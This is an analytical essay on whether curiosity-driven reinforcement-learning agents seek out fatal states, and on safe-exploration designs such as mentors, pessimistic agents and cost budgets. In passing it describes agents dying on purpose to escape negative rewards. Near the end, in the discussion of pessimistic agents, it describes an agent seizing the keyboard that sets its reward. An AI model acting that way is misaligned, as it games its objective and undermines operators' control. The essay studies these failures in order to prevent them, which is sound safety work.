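The best-known tests used Montezuma's Revenge, a game with 24 rooms on its first level and many deadly obstacles. The agent received both the novelty bonus and the game's own rewards. Once it had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!.

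Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A simpler bonus from earlier work, 1/√n for a state visited n times, shows how rarity raises the reward. If the agent has stood in a safe corridor 10,000 times and been in the air above the skull 100 times, it gets a bonus of 0.01 for the corridor and 0.1 for the air above the skull.

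The novelty bonus during one game also peaked at dangerous moments. Of the 21 moments numbered on a graph of the bonus, four are lost lives and eight are narrow escapes from enemies.

The agent's repeated jumps over the skull are decent evidence that novelty can draw an agent towards danger, but much weaker evidence that it draws one towards death. The agent has to clear the skull each time to keep jumping over it. The researchers noticed the behaviour by watching the agent and did not report how often it died. If the behaviour lasts, rarity cannot fully explain it, because each jump makes the next one more familiar.

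The two findings are compatible. The space above the skull is among the places the agent has visited least, so seeking novelty brings it close to danger. Dying would return it to the start of the game, which is among the places it has visited most, so it also has a reason to avoid dying.

The restart is dull only if the bonus depends on earlier games. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that compare a state with lifelong experience from bonuses that start afresh in each episode. With the second kind, the first room counts as new again after every death. If such an agent also counted rewards from later games, it might get more reward by dying once it had run out of new states in its current game.

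### What a game over costs

A learning algorithm can treat a game over as a real end, with no reward after it, or as a continuation, in which the next game's rewards also count. Burda and colleagues illustrate the difference with a player called Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If a game over is treated as a real end, Alice's future reward after failing is zero. This may make her too cautious, since all she actually loses is the time it takes to play through familiar rooms again.

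An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Alice expects 10 units of curiosity bonus if she plays on safely and 14 if she reaches the secret room, and she can try the manoeuvre only once. If she fails, she needs 200 steps to get back to where she was, receives no bonus on the way, and can then collect the safe 10 units. The discount factors below, 0.99 and 0.999, are the two the researchers used.

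| Treatment of a game over | Value of failing | Risk of failure Alice accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Real end | 0 | Below 29% |
| Continuation, discount factor 0.99 | 1.3 | Below 32% |
| Continuation, discount factor 0.999 | 8.2 | Below 69% |
| Continuation, with no steps lost | 10 | Anything short of certainty |

A short-sighted Alice treats the long walk back almost like death, so a patient Alice accepts more than twice as much risk in the same game with the same secret room.

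Burda and colleagues tested both treatments on agents that received only the novelty bonus. The agents found more rooms when a game over was treated as a continuation, and one run with a discount factor of 0.999 reached 21 rooms. This fits the idea that treating a game over as a real end makes agents too timid, though the researchers counted the rooms agents found and didn't measure how many risks they took. The difference shrank when they added the game's own rewards.

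They kept the real end of each episode for those rewards. Otherwise, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. A lifelong novelty bonus gives it no reason to do this, because the reward is no longer new the second time.

A real end to the episode can also make an agent reckless if the agent receives negative rewards while alive. The large-scale study points out that such an agent will try to finish the episode as quickly as possible, like the reward-maximiser in the earlier example whose rewards ranged from −1 to 0.

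Something similar may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which a simulated robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and the arm's collision rate rose to 100 per cent unless its reward included a safety term. The arm loses reward at every step until it reaches the goal, so colliding early would have reduced its total loss. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty. The arm had no curiosity bonus, so crashes that look deliberate are not always caused by curiosity.

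### Surprise and information

Neither of the 2018 bonuses measures what KL-KSA maximises. A prediction can fail because the agent has seen too little, or because the world is random, the network is too simple or its training has gone badly. More experience of the same kind would help only in the first case.

Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, use a bonus closer to true information gain. Like KL-KSA's utility, it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from noise. In practice, they train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the networks disagree. For each number that describes the state, the bonus is

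log₂(1 + d²/σ²)

where d² is the variance of the networks' predictions and σ² is the variance of the noise. (The formula gives an upper bound on the information, here in bits.) If the noise has a variance of 1 and the predictions have a variance of 3, the bonus is 2 bits. Once the networks agree, it is zero, however noisy the world is. A bonus for squared prediction error would still average 1 at every step.

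The large-scale study confirmed that noise can distract an agent that seeks prediction errors. The researchers put a television in a maze of nine rooms and let agents change the channel. The television badly hurt the agents' progress, as the noise tile did in AIXIjs, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

Random network distillation avoids this problem in another way, by having the network make predictions about the current screen instead of the next one. It therefore rewards the agent for seeing unfamiliar screens, whether or not they help it learn how the game works. KL-KSA would have no reason to keep jumping over the skull once it could predict the result of every jump, so the behavior of the agent that kept jumping is weak evidence of what KL-KSA would do.

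Even an agent that seeks disagreement plans differently from KL-KSA. Sukhija and colleagues note that the agent's bonus shrinks as it learns, but that training algorithms often treat the bonus as an ordinary, fixed reward. An agent that assumes its current bonus is permanent cannot plan to leave a dangerous door until last, as KL-KSA does. It may overestimate what it would lose by dying and stay in the corridor, or overestimate what lies behind the door and go through.

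The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. If they all predict that a drop is harmless, their disagreement is zero, and the agent gets neither a bonus for testing the drop nor a warning about it.

### Broken limits and crashes

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether an information-seeking agent respects safety limits. The tests used two simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. An agent called OPAX, which seeks information about how the system moves and takes no account of safety, broke the limits the researchers had set over ten episodes. So did a version of their own agent that relied on its best guess about the dynamics. The full version, which allows for errors in that guess, stayed within the limits. Both OPAX and the full version covered the range of possible motions well.

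OPAX was unsafe by the researchers' standard, but it was not self-destructive. It could keep learning after it crossed their safety limit, so crossing it lost no information. KL-KSA would also cross such a limit if there were something to learn beyond it.

A crash is a better stand-in for death. Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, trained a simulated drone, which could turn its camera independently, to fly through corridors up to 12 metres long. Only one of two versions received an extra reward for each small cube of space it observed for the first time.

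| Obstacles in the corridor | Crashes without the information reward | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 2.6% | 2.9% |

With 30 obstacles, the information reward raised the share of the space that the drone observed from 43.4 to 63.4 per cent, but the drone also crashed three more times per thousand flights. The published figures have no margins of error, so a difference this small may be due to chance.

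Curiosity did little harm here largely because of the design. The drone gains information by looking and does not have to touch anything. It is also penalised for each cube within 0.4 metres that is occupied or still unknown, so it has a reason to keep away from places it hasn't seen. Looking around may even have made it safer. With 30 obstacles and no information reward, drones with a fixed camera crashed in 4.8 per cent of flights, compared with 2.6 per cent for those with a movable one. In other environments, an agent has to bump into things to get the information it seeks.

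These crash rates also come from drones that had finished training, and such figures can miss safety violations during training. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of tests for safe learning, all but one of the methods exceeded the safety limit while training on a simulated humanoid task, although all of them met it at the end. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit, because the agent had to discover what was unsafe before it could avoid it. None of these methods used a curiosity bonus. Measuring how much danger curiosity adds would require comparing two equally inexperienced agents, one with the bonus and one without.

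Robotics researchers often limit the danger before they let a robot explore. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first train the robot's policy and its world model in simulation, partly to prevent catastrophic failure. In their simulated tests, an agent that sought information about all the robot's physical properties at once ended up with weaker policies than one that concentrated on the properties it could determine. For a humanoid with 119 physical properties, their method selected 16.

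*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) warns that a policy trained to maximise information directly "may produce erratic behaviors". The researchers therefore choose informative commands for an existing policy. Such precautions are sensible, but they mean that these experiments provide little evidence of what an unrestrained information-seeker would break.

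Learning systems are sometimes too cautious. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), a simulated humanoid learning to walk barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, even though it was rewarded for lifting them. The researchers added a random network distillation bonus to make it try more foot positions.

If danger is usually unfamiliar, novelty could also serve as a warning. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a safety mechanism intervenes more readily the worse the car's model has predicted recent events. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) had less success penalizing novelty in a simulated racing task, where every run ended over its safety budget. The penalty stayed small throughout training, and the researchers did not measure whether it was higher at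 dangerous moments.

### A world with one life

A game over is not a fatal state for an agent like KL-KSA. If the agent doesn't discount and has unlimited time, it would be indifferent between dying and surviving in Montezuma's Revenge, because everything it could have learned is still there in the next game. Yet it would postpone opening a door that might kill it permanently. An experiment with restarts cannot distinguish this agent from one that would rush through the door.

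Restarts also let the agent learn about death. In the large-scale study, 128 copies of a game typically ran at once, and the agent learned from all of them. It could fall many times and find out that a fall leads back to a dull first room. Suppose a jump kills the player 5 per cent of the time. After a thousand jumps, the agent has seen about 50 deaths and can estimate the risk quite well. An agent with one life has only seen its own jumps succeed, so it can't estimate the risk this way.

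Burda and colleagues suggest that their curious agents did well at games partly because game designers lead players from one challenge to the next, so seeking novelty tends to bring progress. Computable worlds in general are not designed this way, and in some of them the most interesting option is fatal.

Safety limits in simulations also often leave out irreversible harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that a constraint-based method captures irreparable errors only if it allows no violations, or almost none. Many tests instead allow a set number of violations. If the limit is 25 collisions per episode, an agent that collides 24 times counts as safe, which would make no sense if the first collision could destroy it.

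## Can an agent gain information without fatal experiments?

If an agent's first collision could destroy it, it has to know something about collisions before it starts exploring. That knowledge can come from a mentor who acts on its behalf, from a habit of assuming the worst, or from limits that its designers set in advance. Researchers have designed agents that use each of these approaches, but most maximise reward. It is a separate question whether the same protection would work for KL-KSA, which has no reward.

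### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee in response to their theorem about destruction. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that maximises its expected reward, as AIXI would, or lets a mentor choose its action. The mentor could be a person or a program that the designers trust. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about either.

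Let G(m) be the information, in bits, that Mentee expects to gain by following the mentor for m steps. Its chance of deferring is a sum of terms of the form

1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, ηG(m)/m)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. Each length m contributes up to m terms, one for a demonstration that starts now and the others for demonstrations that could have started earlier and would still be under way. (Inq uses the same device to complete its expeditions.) If every term reached its maximum, the sum would be exactly 1. With η = 0.1, an agent that always expected 1 bit per step from the mentor would defer one step in ten. If it expected 0.01 bits per step, it would defer one step in a thousand.

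This chance goes to zero because there is only so much to learn. The argument is easiest to follow for BoMAI, a simpler agent from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which decides once per episode whether the mentor will act. If it expects to gain G bits from the mentor, it defers with probability p = ηG, up to a maximum of 1. An episode therefore brings at least p × G bits on average, which is at least p²/η. The total cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's prior, so

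expected sum of p² over all episodes ≤ η × entropy of the prior

With η = 0.1 and 20 bits of entropy, the sum is at most 2, so the agent can expect at most 200 episodes in which p is 0.1 or more. This bound is on the agent's own expectation. The bound in the true environment is looser but still finite.

The proof for Mentee relies on the same limit, but it is longer because an m-step demonstration requires m deferrals in a row.

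The mentor may always be needed, even if the probability that BoMAI defers to it goes to zero. If BoMAI deferred with probability 1/i in episode i, the squares of these probabilities would add up to only about 1.64. But the mentor would still have to act in about 14 of the first million episodes on average, and this expected number would keep growing without limit.

If its effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, with probability 1. Once it has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would bring. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it keeps observing them. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, so it cannot keep doing worse than the mentor.

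Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee still holds if Mentee is in a trap. Cohen and colleagues promise only that Mentee's exploration is safe, not that Mentee is safe overall. They warn that poor generalisation could lead it to destruction while it is maximising reward.

Suppose, for example, that the reward-maximiser's door from earlier has a 40 per cent chance of being fatal. Whenever Mentee acts for itself, it is a Bayes-optimal reward-maximiser, so it goes in. It would do so even after watching the mentor walk past the door a thousand times. Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it learns only about the mentor from the mentor's behaviour. Its percepts would have been the same whether the door was fatal or safe, so its estimate stays at 40 per cent.

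### A maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser is at least five moves from the start and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Each tile contains a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that enters a trap receives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random.

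Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson sampling agent and its own mentor. It deferred to its mentor in 6.7% ± 2.5% of its steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee might have done better with a better planner, because it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The size of the penalty largely determines this ranking. If one run in 20 ends in a trap early, it lowers the average by about 1.5 per step, which is twice the reward from a dispenser. The averages therefore mostly reflect which agents fell into traps, and Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were. Mentee also beat the mentor, which is more impressive because the mentor wandered at random and Mentee had to learn from it to stay near the dispensers.

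The test is weak evidence about the danger from Mentee's own choices. The agents begin by treating each tile as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. An unknown tile therefore carries a one-in-four chance of −30 forever, which gives an agent that maximises expected reward a strong reason to keep to tiles it knows. A Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor would probably have stood still, earning nothing and surviving. The test did not include such an agent, so the results don't separate the benefit of having a mentor from the benefit of exploring less.

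Mentee's rule for deferring depends only on information, so an agent without a reward could use it. But that agent would still need a way to choose its actions when it isn't deferring. If it followed KL-KSA's plan, it would run its own experiments and eventually open the door. If it deferred at every step, it would learn to predict the results of the mentor's policy, but it might not learn about anything the mentor never does.

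### What an advisor avoids

An agent can learn much more from a mentor if it considers why the mentor avoids some actions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with a finite list of hypotheses, each specifying how the world works and how an advisor would behave in it. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε.

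The agent uses Thompson sampling to choose which hypothesis to act on, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because the real advisor never takes fatal actions. If any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor no chance of taking the action, the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

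Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. In one, the door leads to a wonderful room, and the advisor opens it at least one time in ten. In the other, the door is fatal, and the advisor never opens it. Each time the agent wants to open the door, it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor opens it, the agent can rule out the fatal world. If the advisor leaves it shut 44 times in a row, the probability of the wonderful room falls below 1 per cent. The agent has then learned, without anyone going through the door, that it is almost certainly fatal.

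Kosoy's guarantee is also of a stronger kind than Mentee's because it limits regret, which includes the full loss from an early death. If the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long. The bound on regret, as a share of the greatest possible value, then falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the bound on the number of delegations grows only tenfold.

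The proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, a much narrower setting than the class of all computable environments. The designer also has to adjust the algorithm to the discount factor in advance. The bound on regret grows with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor alone makes the bound useless unless the discount factor is within about 10^(−18) of 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the agent may do far better in practice.

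The safety check does not use reward, so a knowledge-seeker could apply it by choosing the most informative action that passes. But Kosoy defines a trap by the reward it destroys, so the knowledge-seeker would have to rely entirely on the advisor to define what is safe. The advisor would also have to be knowledgeable. If it had never opened the door only because it knew nothing about the door, the agent would mistake that ignorance for evidence of danger.

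### Assuming the worst

An agent could avoid the door without any evidence from an advisor if it gave more attention to bad possibilities. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks the environments by weight and keeps the heaviest ones until together they hold more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

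max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν, h)

The reward-maximiser's door again serves as an example, with only two possible worlds and β = 0.95. If the door has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, the safe world has 90 per cent of the weight, which is less than β, so the agent keeps both worlds. In the worst case, entering yields 0 and staying yields 0.5, so the agent stays. It enters only if the risk is below 5 per cent, whereas AIXI would accept any risk below 50 per cent.

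Because pessimism discourages exploration, this agent also has a mentor. The agent samples a possible world and a possible mentor's policy from its beliefs, then calculates how well that policy would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers when every action has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

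The main safety result of "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, provided a program can recognise the event within certain limits on time and memory. Only the mentor, to whom the agent can defer, might cause such an event for the first time. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

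The proof uses a world that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, the two worlds predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the disastrous world among those it considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers to the mentor. An asymptotically optimal agent must pull the lever an eighth time for the opposite reason, that the next pull might lead to heaven. An eighth pull is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves it to the mentor.

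The required degree of pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent does cause the event first is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the initial weight of the true world and c is the weight of the disastrous world relative to it. Suppose the disastrous world's program is 20 bits longer, so that c is about one in a million, and the true world starts with half the weight. To bring the bound down to 1 per cent, β has to be about 0.999999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising the weight of the true world by having the mentor act for a while first. They also mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and they offer no practical algorithm for a large class of worlds.

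The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both the first use of a cure and the first use of a poison to its mentor.

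Cohen and Hutter also informally describe a dangerous experiment that pessimism might prevent. An agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number someone types on a keyboard or a measure of how satisfied its operators are. Seizing the keyboard would settle the question, so an ordinary Bayesian agent could have a reason to try it. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models on its list would expect a low reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would dissatisfy the operators and the second model would then give a low reward.

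### Pessimism about information

KL-KSA has nothing to be pessimistic about except information. With the original door, which is 90 per cent likely to be fatal, 3 bits behind it and 10 bits left in the corridor, its plans compare as follows (again as an illustration from the definitions):

| Plan | Expected bits | Bits in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door now | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Open it last | 10.77 | 10.15 |
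| Never open it | 10 | 10 |

At worst, the door is fatal, but the agent still gains 0.15 bits by confirming this. A pessimistic knowledge-seeker with enough time therefore opens the door last, just like an ordinary one. If percepts stop at death, the worst case for opening the door last falls to exactly 10 bits, which makes the agent indifferent but still not cautious.

The theorem about unprecedented events does not carry over, because its proof requires that the agent always have something to lose. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive level, so getting zero reward forever would always be a loss. In the corridor, however, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn, and from then on learning nothing more would not be a loss.

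Pessimism does help KL-KSA while it has other things to learn. In the earlier case, where the agent had time for only the corridor or a room holding 100 bits, an ordinary KL-KSA entered the room despite the 90 per cent risk of death. A pessimistic one assigns 0.15 bits to the room and 10 to the corridor, so it stays in the corridor.

### Limits set in advance

If seeking information does not by itself keep an agent out of fatal states, its designers have to add a safety rule. ActSafe, the agent that As and colleagues tested against OPAX, comes closest to a knowledge-seeker with such a rule. In the first stage of its learning, it ignores reward. It is given a function that assigns costs to dangerous states and actions, a budget for the expected cost of an episode, and an initial set of safe policies.

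The agent learns a model of how its body moves, with a margin of error around each prediction. For each policy, it considers the highest expected cost that any dynamics within the margin would produce, and it rejects the policy if this worst case exceeds the budget. It then runs the remaining policy whose path it is least able to predict. The new data narrow the margins, which lowers the worst-case costs and makes more policies available. For example, with a budget of 1, the agent would reject a policy with an estimated cost of 0.6 if the cost could be as high as 1.3. After trying similar policies, it might find that the cost could be no higher than 0.9 and accept the policy.

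As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent keeps within its budget in every episode. This caution reduced performance on the pendulum task, where their agent ended up with a lower reward than the less careful ones. For tasks in which the agent sees through a camera, they also had to let it collect 200,000 steps of data before requiring it to be safe.

A budget for expected cost limits the risk of death without removing it. Suppose death has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of dying in it, so a budget of 0.001 per episode allows a risk of one in a thousand. An agent that used its whole budget in every episode would have a 63 per cent chance of dying within a thousand episodes.

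ActSafe also starts afresh after each episode, which an agent with one life cannot do. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) remove the restarts in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their agent acts only on plans that would bring it back to a known safe region under every model it considers plausible. It heads for an informative state that it could reach under at least one of those models. If it ends up somewhere else, it still learns that the model was wrong. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time. This part of their method uses no reward.

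The agent will never find a safe policy if it can reach that policy only through policies that might be unsafe. Prajapat and colleagues accept this limit because no agent that executes only safe policies could do better. Requiring the agent to be able to return also rules out some harmless traps. For example, the agent would not go through a one-way door into a library unless the library was already in its safe region.

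Two designs from 2026 make such limits more practical. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on, perhaps one learned in a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total exceeds its budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10, it goes ahead when the estimate is 12 but not when it is 16. The cautious policy plays a similar role to Mentee's mentor, but it steps in when the agent is in danger, whereas the mentor steps in when there is something to learn. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within its budget with high probability, and they also tested it on physical hardware.

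In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the search for the worst possible dynamics with a finite sample of plausible ones, and require the agent to be safe in all of them. This is easier to compute, but a sample can miss a rare danger. If the agent assigns 2 per cent probability to worlds where a manoeuvre is fatal, a sample of 20 worlds has a 67 per cent chance of including none of them. The paper can still guarantee safety with high probability because it assumes that the world is regular enough for the sampled models to represent the unsampled ones.

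All four designs rely on this kind of regularity. If small changes in a robot's actions have only small effects, a gentle turn is evidence about a slightly sharper one. But the universal class also contains worlds in which the result of a lever's eighth pull is unrelated to the results of the first seven. A universal agent that had to be safe in every world it considered could not do anything, because every action is fatal in some world. This is why Cohen and Hutter's pessimist ignores the least likely worlds, and why As and colleagues call safe exploration ill-posed without assumptions about the dynamics.

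### A door nobody has opened

One can object that mentors and safety limits do not help with dangers that nobody has encountered, because both rely on what people already know. A surgeon teaching an agent to operate cannot vouch for an operation that no one has performed, and a designer cannot set a penalty for a danger that no one has imagined.

Cohen and colleagues reply that a mentor may avoid a danger without recognising it. Some disastrous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out, but they might not see anything wrong if an agent began to. A mentor who demonstrates is therefore safer in this respect than a supervisor who watches and intervenes. If people could reliably spot risky actions as they arose, Cohen and colleagues would prefer supervision, because it interferes less with an agent that otherwise works well.

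The reply is good on safety, at least for an agent that takes only actions its mentor might take. Cohen and Hutter's theorem makes this precise by showing that their agent probably avoids unprecedented disasters that neither it nor the mentor can describe. The reply gives less support for Mentee's safety, because Mentee may still do something new when acting on its own.

The reply does not help the agent gain the knowledge, however. An agent that follows the mentor never finds out what is behind the door if the mentor never opens it. If the mentor does open it, the agent runs the same risk as before, because the mentor is choosing the agent's actions. A knowledge-seeker that obeys a limit has the same problem. It can look through a window if there is one, or learn from what happened to other robots if any have gone in. Otherwise, for as long as the agent exists, it stays 90 per cent sure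 that the door is fatal. It therefore gives up KL-KSA's guarantee of learning to predict the results of actions it does not take.

Parents deal with this problem partly by trying to make the child's world nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, as Cohen and colleagues point out: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not". By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. An agent without a reward could be raised in a similarly safe environment, where anything it learned about falls would improve its estimates of the risks outside. But once it had learned everything else, KL-KSA would still have a reason to test those estimates, so it would always need the limit.
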